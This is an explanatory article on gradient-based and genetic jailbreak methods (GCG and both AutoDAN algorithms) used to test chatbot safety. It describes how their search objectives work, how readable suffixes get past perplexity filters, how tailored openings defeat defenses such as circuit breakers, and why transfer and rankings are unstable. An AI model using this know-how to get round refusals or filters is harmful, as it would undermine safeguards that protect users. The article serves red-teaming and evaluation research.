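# Gradient-Based Test Prompts for Language Models: AutoDAN, Poor Transfer and Unstable Rankings

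## What is a gradient-based test prompt, and what is it meant to measure?

A gradient-based test prompt is an input for testing a language model's safety, part of which an algorithm has written using a model's internal calculations. The tester starts with a request that the model should refuse, the algorithm adds text to it, and the tester checks whether the model still refuses. Two well-known algorithms of this kind, both from 2023, are GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), whose additions usually look like gibberish, and AutoDAN, which writes readable text.

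Researchers first built these prompts to show that chatbot safeguards could fail. Many now use them to measure how safe a chatbot is, or to rank several. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that adversarial testing used to yield mostly qualitative information about weaknesses, but that people increasingly treat its success rates as measurements. Whether a prompt can support a measurement depends on how the tester built it and which model they used to build it.

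### Tokens, probabilities and refusals

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A chatbot produces a reply by picking a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given the tokens before it. For example, a phrase whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36.

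Models learn these probabilities from huge quantities of internet text, some of it objectionable, so developers add safety training. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies and developers adjust the model towards the kind people prefer, including refusals of harmful requests. After a harmful request, a safety-trained model gives a high probability to the first words of a refusal and a very low one to the first words of a helpful answer. Testers want to measure the model's robustness, which *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) defines as its ability to stay safe when someone is deliberately trying to make it unsafe.

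### Loss, gradient and access

A gradient-based attack usually adds a suffix, a run of tokens after the request. To choose the tokens it needs a numerical goal, and the usual one is to make a prescribed opening likely: a short phrase of agreement that restates the request, as if the model were about to comply. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, the paper that introduced GCG, reasoned that a model that has begun a reply in this way will probably go on to supply the harmful content. The attack tracks its progress with a loss, a number that falls as the prescribed opening becomes more likely:

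loss = −log p(prescribed opening | request + suffix)

The vertical bar means "given". With natural logarithms, an opening with a one-in-a-thousand chance has a loss of about 6.9, and an opening with an even chance has a loss of about 0.7.

Finding a suffix that lowers the loss requires a large search. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix allows about 640,000 single-token changes, far too many to try at every step. GCG narrows them down using the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if the numbers that represent each token inside the model shifted slightly. It uses the gradient to estimate which replacements are likely to lower the loss, without running the model on each one. The estimate is rough because replacing a token changes its numbers by a large amount, so GCG then runs the model on a sample of the promising candidates to get their exact loss.

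Calculating a gradient requires the model's weights, the numbers set during training. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's inner workings and may only be able to send it queries. White-box attacks are easy to set up on an open model such as Meta's Llama 2, because anyone can download its weights. Outsiders have only black-box access to a closed model such as GPT-4, so they cannot run a gradient-based attack on it, but they can build a prompt on an open model and then try it on the closed one.

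### Scoring an attack

A prompt's source model is the model used to build it, and the tested model is the one being examined. In a direct test, they are the same model. A prompt transfers if it succeeds on a tested model other than its source model. A transferable suffix works on many models, while a universal suffix works on many requests. The two properties are easy to confuse because papers often claim both at once.

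A judge must also decide whether the prompt succeeded. The judge may be a person, a rule that searches the reply for certain phrases, or another language model. A low loss is not enough to show success, because a model may agree and then do something harmless. Zou and colleagues point out that a suffix could get the model to start agreeably just by asking for a joke instead. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that the judge's decisions only approximate, often poorly, the standard of harm the tester cares about.

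The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which the judge decides that the attack succeeded. If a tester tries an attack on 150 requests and the judge counts 75 harmful replies, the ASR is 50%. If the same model gives harmful replies to 15 of those requests without the suffix, its baseline is 10% and the suffix has added 40 percentage points. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, report this difference because an ASR alone does not show whether the attack had any effect. The 50% is also imprecise, since Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes in 150 trials give a 95% confidence interval from about 42% to 58%.

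### From image classifiers to chatbots

The idea is older than chatbots. By 2004, according to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers had shown how to fool the simple classifiers in spam filters. The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They calculated barely visible changes to images that made a neural network misclassify the images. To their surprise, many of the altered images also fooled other networks.

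The share of altered images that also fooled a second network depended heavily on the pair of networks. In an experiment with six small classifiers of handwritten digits, each set of altered images caused 100% errors on its source network and 2% to 87% on the others. The alterations did not cause all of those errors. One classifier got 21.2% of its unaltered training images wrong and 21.1% of a set built against a different network, so the alteration had no visible effect on it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then introduced a much faster way to calculate such images. They attributed both the weakness and its spread across networks to the networks' largely linear behavior.

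Text was harder to attack, since nobody can change a word by an imperceptible amount. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) instead used the gradient to pick replacement tokens, an approach that GCG later adapted. They looked for universal triggers, short sequences of tokens that push a model towards a chosen output when added to any input. Putting three unrelated words in front of positive film reviews cut one classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Wallace and colleagues reported that triggers transferred to other models on every task they tried.

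In 2023 Zou and colleagues applied the approach to safety-trained chatbots. They built suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open models, using 25 harmful requests, and then tested them on 388 requests. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of these without a suffix, and with 86.6% when the testers tried four suffixes and counted a success if any one worked. Anthropic's Claude 2 complied with 2.1% in the same four-suffix test. Meade and colleagues later found that transfer was inconsistent across 13 open models. Zou and colleagues had described their suffixes as highly transferable, which many readers took to mean that a suffix built on one model would work on most others. On the paper's website, Zou and colleagues said they expected some of their exact suffixes to stop working in time, because they had shown the results to the companies before publication.

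### Three uses of a generated prompt

People use generated prompts to prove that a weakness exists, to test one model directly, and to build a fixed test set for comparing models.

Showing that a model has a weakness takes the least evidence. If a developer claims that its model never helps with a certain kind of crime, a single prompt that obtains such help refutes the claim, even if an algorithm needed hundreds of steps to find the prompt and it fails on every other model. The reply must actually be harmful, and the judge must classify it correctly. Even the 2.1% success rate on Claude 2 is evidence of a weakness, because Claude 2 complied with none of the 388 requests without a suffix. A failed prompt is much weaker evidence that a model lacks the weakness, because another prompt might have succeeded.

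In a direct test the tester runs the attack afresh on one model, over many requests, and reports how often it succeeds. The resulting ASR describes the model and the attack together. Zou and colleagues ran such tests on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, and Llama 2 always came out as the more robust of the two, but the size of the gap depended on the procedure:

| Procedure | ASR on Vicuna-7B | ASR on Llama-2-7B-Chat |
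|---|---|---|
| GCG, a separate suffix for each request | 99% | 56% |
| GCG, one suffix for all requests, tried on new requests | 98% | 84% |
| AutoPrompt (an older algorithm), one suffix for all requests, tried on new requests | 98% | 35% |

A low attack success rate (ASR) in a direct test can mean that the model is robust, or that the attack is bad at finding prompts that work on that model. Llama 2, for example, would have seemed fairly safe from universal suffixes based on the AutoPrompt figures alone. It is safest to treat the rate as a minimum that a better attack may raise.

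Direct tests also take a lot of compute. Beyer and colleagues count 256,000 forward passes (runs of the model to get its probabilities) and 500 backward passes (which produce the gradients) for GCG to attack a single request at its default settings. Outsiders cannot run the attack on closed models at all. The alternative, which takes less compute, is to build the prompts once and give the same set to every model.

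The comparison can be unfair even though every model gets identical inputs, because of how the prompts were chosen. At each step the algorithm kept whatever lowered the loss on the source model, so how hard a prompt is for any other model depends partly on how closely that model resembles the source. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) made this point about image classifiers. A model that resists a transferred attack may not be robust in general, because the attack's success depends so much on how similar the two models are.

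Another problem with a fixed prompt set built on one of the models being compared is that the ASR measures different things for different models. It measures how well a direct attack worked on the source model, but only how well the same prompts transferred to the others. Chouldechova and colleagues use the term "conceptual coherence" for the requirement that two rates estimate comparable quantities before anyone compares them. Their example of a violation is a medical study that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another, a flaw that adding more patients would not fix.

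Wallace and colleagues built triggers to make a reading-comprehension model called BiDAF give a false answer of their choosing, then tried the same triggers on a model that used a different representation of words, called ELMo. The trigger for "who" questions succeeded 48.3% of the time on BiDAF and 4.2% on the ELMo model. The trigger for "why" questions succeeded 31.6% of the time on BiDAF and 49.7% on the ELMo model. A tester who used only the "who" trigger would conclude that BiDAF was much weaker than the ELMo model, but using only the "why" trigger would reverse that ranking.

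Two triggers are a small sample, but a larger study of ordinary language tests found a similar instability. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered existing test questions rather than generating attacks. They removed the questions that a chosen model found easy, and repeated this with 18 different models as the filter. The ranking of the models changed with the filter, and models did especially badly on questions filtered with the pretrained model they were built from. Some of the changes in ranking may be noise, since on two of the four tasks the toughest filters left all the scores between about 35% and 45%, where a few answers can move a model several places. More questions would reduce that noise but not the extra penalty on the model that did the filtering.

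## How do GCG and AutoDAN build a prompt?

GCG and AutoDAN both search for a suffix that makes the prescribed opening as likely as possible on the source model. GCG starts with a suffix of fixed length and improves it by swapping one token at a time. *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead writes the suffix from left to right and is designed to keep it readable.

### The shared objective

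Both algorithms try to maximize the same quantity:

log p(prescribed opening | request + suffix)

This is the loss from the previous section with its sign reversed. The logarithm turns a product of token probabilities into a sum, so each token of the opening adds a separate amount to the loss. If an opening has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02. The least likely token adds the most. When a safety-trained model receives a harmful request, this token is usually the first, because the model would otherwise start a refusal there.

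The model also receives text that the attack does not change. A chatbot wraps each message in a template that marks where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. The template often includes a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. The attack calculates the probability of the opening with all of this text in place, so changing the template or system prompt changes the loss. For example, Zhu and colleagues attacked Llama 2 with an empty system prompt, while Zou and colleagues had used the longer default of the time.

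Zou and colleagues made the attack aim for an opening that restates the request. They considered aiming for a complete harmful answer, but a request has many possible answers, and the source model may be more likely to give a different one from the one the tester wrote. A complete answer would also tie the suffix to a single request, and they wanted one suffix that worked on many. Aiming for the opening avoids both problems, though it favors models that tend to start their replies that way.

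### Why the gradient is only a rough guide

The algorithm can only replace a token in the suffix or leave it, so it can't make the small changes that an attack on an image classifier can. That attack can make a pixel slightly brighter, check the gradient again and continue.

A model looks up each token in a table to get a list of numbers called its embedding. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) explain in *ADAPT* that this lookup is equivalent to a multiplication. The algorithm represents the token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 for the chosen token and a 0 for every other, and multiplies it by the table. Unlike a lookup, this multiplication has a gradient, so the algorithm can calculate how the loss would change if any of those zeros rose slightly. One backward pass calculates this for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the suffix, which covers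 all 640,000 possible swaps.

The estimate for a single swap is:

estimated change in loss = gradient · (new embedding − old embedding)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The formula treats the slope at the old token as constant all the way to the new one, so its prediction can be badly wrong. Suppose that each token were represented by one number x, that the loss were (x − 1)², and that the current token were at x = 0, where the loss is 1 and the slope is −2. For a replacement at x = 0.5, the formula predicts that the loss will fall by 1, and it actually falls by 0.75. For a replacement at x = 3, the formula predicts a fall of 6, but the loss rises by 3, so an algorithm that relied only on the slope would wrongly choose x = 3 over x = 0.5.

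*GlitchMiner* (2024) uses a related search to find tokens that models handle badly. It makes the same point about real models, that the estimate is most accurate close to the current token. Other tokens may be far from it, so the estimate may be less accurate for them.

Cardoso and colleagues measured how rough the gradient's estimate is. They used GCG to look for text that strongly activates particular internal features of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, rather than to attack safety training. For 50 features, they sampled swaps from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest and recorded which ones helped. Tokens near the top of the ranking helped only a little more often than tokens near the bottom, although the biggest improvements clustered near the top. When they instead drew candidates from the model's own next-token predictions, they found many helpful swaps that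 the gradient had ranked poorly. The results may differ for an attack on a chatbot, but the estimate works in the same way.

GCG and AutoDAN use the gradient only to shortlist candidates, then test them exactly by running the model on them. HotFlip, an early method, tested only one candidate per step, according to *GlitchMiner*, and AutoPrompt later added the large batch of exact tests. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) relies on exact tests even more, because it replaces GCG's computed gradient with a predicted one. The prediction need not be exact, since the method still uses the true loss to choose each swap.

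Zou and colleagues compared search methods by using each to try to make Vicuna-7B produce 100 specific harmful strings word for word, which can be checked without a judge. GCG succeeded on 88 and AutoPrompt on 25. Two methods that use the gradient to adjust continuous numbers, rather than testing swaps of real tokens, succeeded on none. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG succeeded on 57 and AutoPrompt on 3.

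### GCG: one swap at a time

With the settings that Zou and colleagues used, GCG works as follows:

1. Start with a placeholder suffix of 20 tokens, such as a row of exclamation marks.
2. Run the model forwards and backwards once to get the gradient for every token in the vocabulary at all 20 positions.
3. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most promising gradients. This gives 5,120 possible swaps.
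4. Pick 512 of these swaps at random, and make 512 copies of the suffix with one swap in each.
5. Run the model on every copy to get its exact loss, and keep the copy with the lowest.
6. Return to step 2, and stop after 500 rounds.

The algorithm is "greedy" because it takes the best available swap without looking ahead, and the "coordinate" is the position it changes. Shortlisting eliminates more than 99% of the 640,000 possible swaps, and the algorithm then runs exact tests on a tenth of the shortlist.

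These settings give the 256,000 forward passes and 500 backward passes mentioned in the previous section. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) report a budget of 513,000 model evaluations for an attack built on two models. That matches 500 rounds on each model, with 512 passes per round for the candidates and one for the gradient. They estimate that GCG takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an attack on an image classifier. Zhu and colleagues timed a round at about 4.4 seconds for Vicuna-7B on one data-center GPU, so 500 rounds take about 37 minutes for one request.

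Nearly all of that time goes on the exact tests. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) counts the gradient calculation as equal to three forward passes, which is less than 1% of a round with 512 candidates. The easiest way to speed up GCG is therefore to test fewer candidates, and that paper uses 128 per round. In *AutoDAN*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) allowed GCG 1,000 rounds. Results reported for "GCG" may therefore come from searches that used very different amounts of computation, and a shorter search can make the same model look safer.

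AutoPrompt picks one position in the suffix in advance and tests all its candidates there, while GCG spreads the same number of candidates over the whole suffix. Zou and colleagues call this a seemingly minor change, but it accounts for the gap between the two algorithms on Llama 2 in the previous section.

GCG samples its candidates at random, so two runs on the same request can end with different suffixes. A greedy search can get stuck at a suffix that no single swap improves, even though changing two tokens together would help. In the published algorithm, the best of the 512 copies replaces the current suffix even if that copy is worse, so the loss sometimes rises from one round to the next.

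Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from the same starting text to check how much the search path affects the result. The typical gap between the best and worst runs was 20% of the strongest activation that ordinary text had produced for the feature. The starting text also mattered, with a fluent start beating a random one in 62% of comparisons. In a safety test, one failed run on a request is therefore weak evidence that GCG cannot find a suffix for it.

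To build a universal suffix, GCG adds up the losses and gradients from several requests and looks for token swaps that lower the total loss. Zou and colleagues got better results by starting with one request and adding another each time the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. They also added up losses from several source models, which is simplest when the models use the same tokenizer.

GCG edits tokens, but a chatbot user can only send text. If GCG places the tokens "note" and "book" side by side, the chatbot may convert the text "notebook" into a single token, and the model then receives an input that GCG never tested. Most implementations discard suffixes that change when converted to text and back, but they check the suffix on its own and miss mergers with the words around it. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for robustness tests, checks the whole conversation instead. In 94% of 3,000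 GCG runs, this caught impossible token sequences that the usual check had missed.

### Perplexity filters

Nothing in GCG's objective rewards readable text, and its suffixes usually mix word fragments, symbols and punctuation. That makes them easy to detect. The standard detector uses perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(average of −log p(token | preceding text))

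A perplexity of 12 means the text is as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among 12 equally likely tokens. A perplexity filter blocks or flags any prompt whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold. A windowed filter applies the test to short stretches of the prompt, so that a long readable passage cannot hide a few strange words.

Jain and colleagues set the threshold just high enough to let through every harmful request in their test set when it had no suffix. They then added GCG suffixes and tested the filter with five open models. At most 1% of the prompts passed the basic filter on any model, and none passed the windowed one. On average, the basic filter also stopped about 6% of ordinary instructions and the windowed one about 9%, which Jain and colleagues considered too many for a filter that rejects whatever it flags. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*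 (2025) lists code, web addresses and mathematics as likely false alarms. It also reports that a perplexity filter worked very well against an attack that produces unreadable text but poorly against attacks that produce readable text.

An attacker who knows about the filter could add a readability term to GCG's loss. Jain and colleagues tried this with several weights and found that GCG could not produce suffixes that were both readable and effective. With a weight of 0.1, almost all the prompts passed the basic filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. With higher weights, the attack succeeded less often than the plain requests did.

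Zhu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that changing an early word can alter the meaning of everything after it, so it is hard to repair a sentence one token at a time. The second is that if GCG considers readability only in the exact tests, the shortlist already chosen by the gradient may contain no readable tokens.

### AutoDAN: one new token at a time

The AutoDAN algorithm of Zhu and colleagues avoids both problems. It starts with an empty suffix and adds tokens from left to right, as a language model does when it writes, and never changes a token after choosing it. It considers readability both in the shortlist and in the exact tests.

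The readability score comes from the source model: AutoDAN treats a token as readable if the model gives it a high probability of coming next, after the request and the suffix so far. To draw up the shortlist, it adds the logarithm of this probability to the gradient's estimate of how much the token would help the attack:

shortlist score = 3 × gradient gain + log p(token | request + suffix so far)

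The gradient gain is the estimated rise in the log-probability of the prescribed opening. AutoDAN keeps the 512 tokens with the highest scores and runs the model on each. It then replaces the estimate with the exact value:

final score = 100 × log p(prescribed opening | request + suffix so far + token) + log p(token | request + suffix so far)

The weights of 3 and 100 differ so much because gradients and log-probabilities have different scales. Zhu and colleagues chose both by trial on their training requests. With a weight of 100, a token that raises the log-probability of the opening by 0.05 gains 5 points, enough to make up for being about 150 times less likely as the next word.

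AutoDAN samples a token from the candidates rather than always taking the one with the highest final score, so repeated runs give varied prompts. A token that scores one point higher than another is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

The gradient depends on which token is in the new position, so AutoDAN starts with a random one. It then repeats the two steps, using each new choice to calculate the next gradient, and stops when the same token scores highest twice. This takes about four rounds, and the token then becomes a permanent part of the suffix. The top score can never get worse because the current token always stays on the shortlist.

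A round of AutoDAN takes about as much computation as a round of GCG, but each round gets slower as the suffix grows, taking twice as long at 100 to 150 tokens. On Vicuna-7B, the success rate usually peaked within 50 tokens, or about 200 rounds.

### How AutoDAN adapts to the sentence

AutoDAN's freedom to choose a word depends on the words before it. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, many words could follow "by", but "by inject" almost has to continue with "ing". Entropy measures how widely probability is spread across the possible next tokens. It is high when many tokens have similar probabilities and low when a few have most of the probability.

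AutoDAN has no special rule for the two cases, because adding the scores takes care of them. Suppose that it must choose among four harmless words, and that the gradient gains are the same in two different sentences. The first sentence leaves few natural choices (low entropy), while the second leaves many (high entropy). The shortlist scores are:

| Word | Gradient gain | 3 × gain | Log-probability, low entropy | Score | Log-probability, high entropy | Score |
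|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.6 | −1 | −0.4 | −2.0 | −1.4 |
| Second | 0.9 | 2.7 | −2 | **0.7** | −2.1 | 0.6 |
| Third | 1.5 | 4.5 | −5 | −0.5 | −2.2 | 2.3 |
| Fourth | 2.0 | 6.0 | −9 | −3.0 | −2.3 | **3.7** |

The fourth word helps the attack most in both sentences. But in the low-entropy sentence its probability is only about 1 in 8,000, and the penalty for this outweighs its gain, so the second word ranks first as a compromise between the two. In the high-entropy sentence, all four words are about equally natural, with log-probabilities that differ by no more than 0.3. The gradient gain therefore decides the ranking, and the fourth word ranks first.

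Zhu and colleagues show the same effect with real tokens. When many tokens could come next in the sentence, only one of the five most readable stayed in the top five after AutoDAN added the attack term, compared with four when few tokens could come next.

The AutoDAN paper also tests which parts of the algorithm matter by removing them. Without the attack term in either the shortlist or the final score, the success rate fell almost to zero. Without the readability term in the shortlist, perplexity rose above 100, which supports the paper's explanation of why GCG with a readability term fails.

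### What readability costs

To test AutoDAN against a perplexity filter, Zhu and colleagues collected more than 20,000 real user prompts and set the threshold at 884, which flagged 10% of them. They then built universal suffixes on Vicuna-7B and tried them on new requests, counting any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success.

| Method | Perplexity of the suffix | ASR without a filter | ASR with the filter |
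|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 287,884 | 96% | 0% |
| GCG with a readability term | 1,143 | 87% | 21% |
| AutoDAN | 12 | 88% | 88% |

The median perplexity of the real user prompts was 126, so AutoDAN's suffixes were more predictable than most of those prompts. A filter strict enough to bring AutoDAN's success rate below 60% would have flagged over 90% of the normal prompts. Many of the suffixes also resembled tricks people had already found by hand, such as moving the request into a fictional setting, although AutoDAN was given no examples of them. Zhu and colleagues report that AutoDAN's suffixes transferred better than GCG's to two OpenAI models.

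Without a filter, GCG did better on Vicuna, and on Llama 2 keeping prompts readable lowered the success rate much more. Zhu and colleagues built suffixes for Llama-2-7B-Chat from single requests and tested them on 25 others. With the default weight of 100 on the attack term, AutoDAN succeeded 11% of the time, about the same as GCG. With a weight of 150 it succeeded 35% of the time, but the average perplexity rose from 225 to 769. Success rates varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points at the higher weight. Llama 2 would therefore have looked about three times as robust to a tester who kept the default weight as to one who raised it.

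### The other AutoDAN

Liu and colleagues published a different algorithm in the same year and also called it AutoDAN. Both algorithms are named after "Do Anything Now", a family of handwritten prompts that ask a chatbot to play a character without restrictions. Liu and colleagues' algorithm is a genetic search that uses no gradients. It improves a population of prompts by keeping, combining and altering the best ones.

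The search starts from a handwritten prompt that has already worked in some cases. A language model rewrites it in many ways to create the first population. The algorithm scores each version by the log-probability of the prescribed opening on the source model, the same quantity that GCG and the other AutoDAN try to raise. It keeps the best versions unchanged, picks parents from the rest, favoring high scores, and exchanges sentences between them. A language model then rephrases some of the results. At a second level, the search gives each word the average score of the prompts that contain it, then replaces words with higher-scoring near-synonyms. The search ends when the source model's reply contains no stock refusal phrase or when the algorithm reaches its maximum number of rounds.

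The prompts stay readable because people and language models wrote all the material. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the prompts succeeded on 61% of requests as judged by a keyword rule, compared with 45% for GCG and 2% for the handwritten prompt alone. Part of that success comes from the handwritten prompt. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with a plain instruction to answer every question in a simpler version of the algorithm, the success rate on Llama 2 fell from 42% to 27%. Zhu and colleagues call this reliance on existing prompts a weakness of genetic methods, but they acknowledge that such methods can achieve high success rates on Llama 2 with readable prompts, which their own algorithm could not do.

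The genetic search uses no gradients, but it still depends on the source model. The model's probabilities determine which prompts survive, and its replies determine when the search stops. The search needs less access to the model than a gradient-based search does, since it can run on any model that reports the probability of a given reply.

The shared name makes published results easy to misread. *AdversariaLLM* describes its "AutoDAN" attack as a genetic algorithm, so its results are not direct evidence about the gradient-based version. Perplexity figures from the two AutoDAN papers are not comparable either. Both groups ran GCG on Vicuna-7B, but Zhu and colleagues report an average perplexity of 287,884, while Liu and colleagues report 1,532. Zhu and colleagues scored only the suffix, using Vicuna-13B, whereas Liu and colleagues used GPT-2, a much older and smaller model.

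### Changes since 2023

Later researchers have modified nearly every part of GCG. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) lists methods that change the objective, the starting suffix or the position of the added text, and others that train models on successful suffixes to write new ones. Its own method keeps GCG's swaps but replaces the single long search with several short ones and continues the promising ones. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) studies where to put the added text, such as before the request.

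Some of the gains depend on how replies are judged. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) tested a version of GCG with simulated annealing, a technique that sometimes accepts a worse swap to avoid getting stuck. This made the search more varied and did well when the judge looked only at how a reply began, but it brought limited benefit when GPT-4o judged the reply's meaning.

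In *Claudini* (2026), AI coding agents started with more than 30 existing attack methods and produced algorithms that beat all of them, mostly by recombining and tuning existing parts. A direct test with standard GCG can therefore miss a large share of a model's weaknesses.

*Claudini* sorts GCG's successors into three groups. Some swap tokens as GCG does, some adjust continuous numbers and convert them back into tokens, and some search without gradients. In its tests, all of them have the same goal as GCG, to make one particular model more likely to produce a text the tester chose in advance.

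## What ties a prompt to the model it was built on?

The source model influences a test prompt at every stage of the search, from the first gradient to the choice of which finished prompt to keep. The prescribed opening of the reply also ties the prompt to the source model, because models naturally begin compliant replies in different ways. An opening that suits one model can be hard to force on another, which makes the second model look more robust than it is.

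### Where the source model enters the search

A GCG suffix results from up to 500 token swaps, each determined by the source model's gradients and exact losses. The algorithm will keep a swap that helps only on the source, and it will almost never keep one that doesn't help there, even if it would help on ten other models. A token can lower the loss equally well by exploiting a weakness that many models share or a quirk of the source model's weights.

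The tokenizer matters because GCG can only choose tokens from the source model's vocabulary. A model with a different tokenizer may split the same text differently, so it receives a sequence that the algorithm never scored. This probably happens more often with strange word fragments than with ordinary words. AutoDAN stores its suffix as text and converts it back into tokens after each addition, but this keeps the suffix consistent only on the source model.

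The loss also depends on the chat template. Llama 2, for example, starts every reply with an invisible space token. Beyer and colleagues found that GCG makes much slower progress if the tester leaves that token out of the prescribed opening.

The readability of AutoDAN's suffixes, measured by perplexity, also depends on the source model. Zhu and colleagues report perplexities of 12 for suffixes built on Vicuna-7B, 42 on Guanaco-7B, 63 on Pythia-12B and 225 on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Vicuna-7B's figure may be low partly because they measured perplexity with Vicuna-13B, and two models from the same family probably assign words more similar probabilities than most pairs of models do.

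Finally, a search produces many prompts, and the tester has to pick one. For both GCG and AutoDAN, Zhu and colleagues kept the prompt with the highest success rate on the training requests. This method favors prompts that did well by chance. For example, if a search produces 100 prompts that would each work on half of all requests, with independent results, and the tester tries them all on 25 training requests, the best one will typically succeed on about 19, or 76%, although it is no better than the rest. Its extra successes are due to chance on those requests and that model, so they will not carry over to new requests or other models.

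Success can drop sharply on new requests even when the model stays the same. GCG suffixes built on Vicuna-7B from a single request always worked on that request but worked on only 44% of new ones. AutoDAN's suffixes also always worked on their original request, and they worked on 78% of new ones.

### What the prescribed opening leaves out

Ideally, an attack would maximize the probability of getting any harmful reply at all:

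p(harmful reply | request + suffix) = sum of p(reply | request + suffix) over all harmful replies

*AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024), a later paper with the same first author as AutoDAN, calls this the oracle objective. It is impractical to calculate because a request has far too many possible harmful replies. The substitute is the probability of the prescribed opening, which is the total probability of all replies that start with those words. It therefore includes harmless replies that start that way and leaves out harmful replies that start differently.

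Suppose a suffix makes each of two models give a harmful reply half the time. The first model starts 80% of its harmful replies with the prescribed opening, and the second starts 2% of its harmful replies that way. If no harmless reply starts with the opening, the opening's probability is 0.4 on the first model and 0.01 on the second, so the losses are 0.9 and 4.6. The suffix is equally dangerous on both models, but a search on the second would probably discard it.

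Beyer and colleagues tested how natural the usual opening is with a harmless request to write a blog post about a programming library. They calculated each model's loss on an opening that began "Sure, here's" and restated the request. The losses differed considerably, which suggests that the opening does not suit all models equally. Several models with extra safety training had extremely high losses, although there was nothing to refuse. Beyer and colleagues think these models' training data probably contained openings of this form. A low ASR on such a model may therefore reflect how unlikely it is to produce a particular phrase more than its ability to recognize harm.

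### How much the opening changes the scores

Llama 3 usually starts its replies with "Here" rather than "Sure". When the *AdvPrefix* researchers replaced "Sure, here" with "Here" and ran GCG on Llama 3 again, the final losses fell and the success rates rose. They then chose openings for each model and request automatically, and compared them with the usual opening on 50 requests:

| Tested model | GCG, usual opening | GCG, chosen opening | AutoDAN, usual opening | AutoDAN, chosen opening |
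|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13% | 24% | 26% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13% | 55% | 5% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 45% | 51% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11% | 42% | 20% | 36% |

With GCG, the four models look about equally robust under the usual opening, but Llama 2 is clearly the most robust under the chosen openings. In the AutoDAN tests, Llama 3 goes from the most robust of the four to the least. The GCG and AutoDAN columns are not directly comparable, because GCG added a 20-token suffix while AutoDAN wrote a whole 200-token prompt.

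More natural wording accounts for only part of the improvement. The researchers also favored openings that often led to a harmful answer, and they used the same judge to choose the openings and to score the attacks. But the improvements held up with three other judges, and the simple change from "Sure, here" to "Here" shows that wording matters by itself.

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, went further by letting the goal change during the search. Their version of GCG samples replies from the tested model, has a judge score them, and favors suffixes that raise the probability of the more harmful replies. On 200 requests, aiming for the usual opening gave an ASR of 32% on Llama 2 7B and 35% on Llama 3 8B, a difference that chance could easily explain. The adaptive version gave 56% and 73%, so Llama 2 now looked clearly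 more robust. On Vicuna-7B the rate rose only from 86% to 95%, partly because it had little room to rise. Here too the same judge guided the search and scored the results, so some of the gains may come from exploiting the judge's mistakes, although Geisler and colleagues found no systematic problem in a random sample of replies.

They also tested which part of GCG benefits most from the adaptive goal. On Llama 3, choosing swaps at random and using the adaptive goal only in the exact tests worked much better than standard GCG, which uses the gradient to choose swaps. The goal used in the exact tests may therefore matter more than the gradient.

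The fixed opening was most misleading for a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a defense that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. Standard GCG succeeded on 2% of requests and the adaptive version on 23%, rising to 50% on a subset for which the researchers already had harmful replies from the undefended Llama 3 to guide the search. Standard GCG reached only 14% with openings chosen by the *AdvPrefix* method. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) offers a possible reason: even an opening chosen for one model stays fixed once the search begins, while the model's likely replies change with every new suffix.

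A defense can also do well because its developers trained it on the same openings that the attacks use. Beyer and colleagues give the example of R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG. It also resists other attacks that aim for the usual openings, but it remains vulnerable to PAIR, which uses a language model to rewrite the prompt and relies much less on a particular opening.

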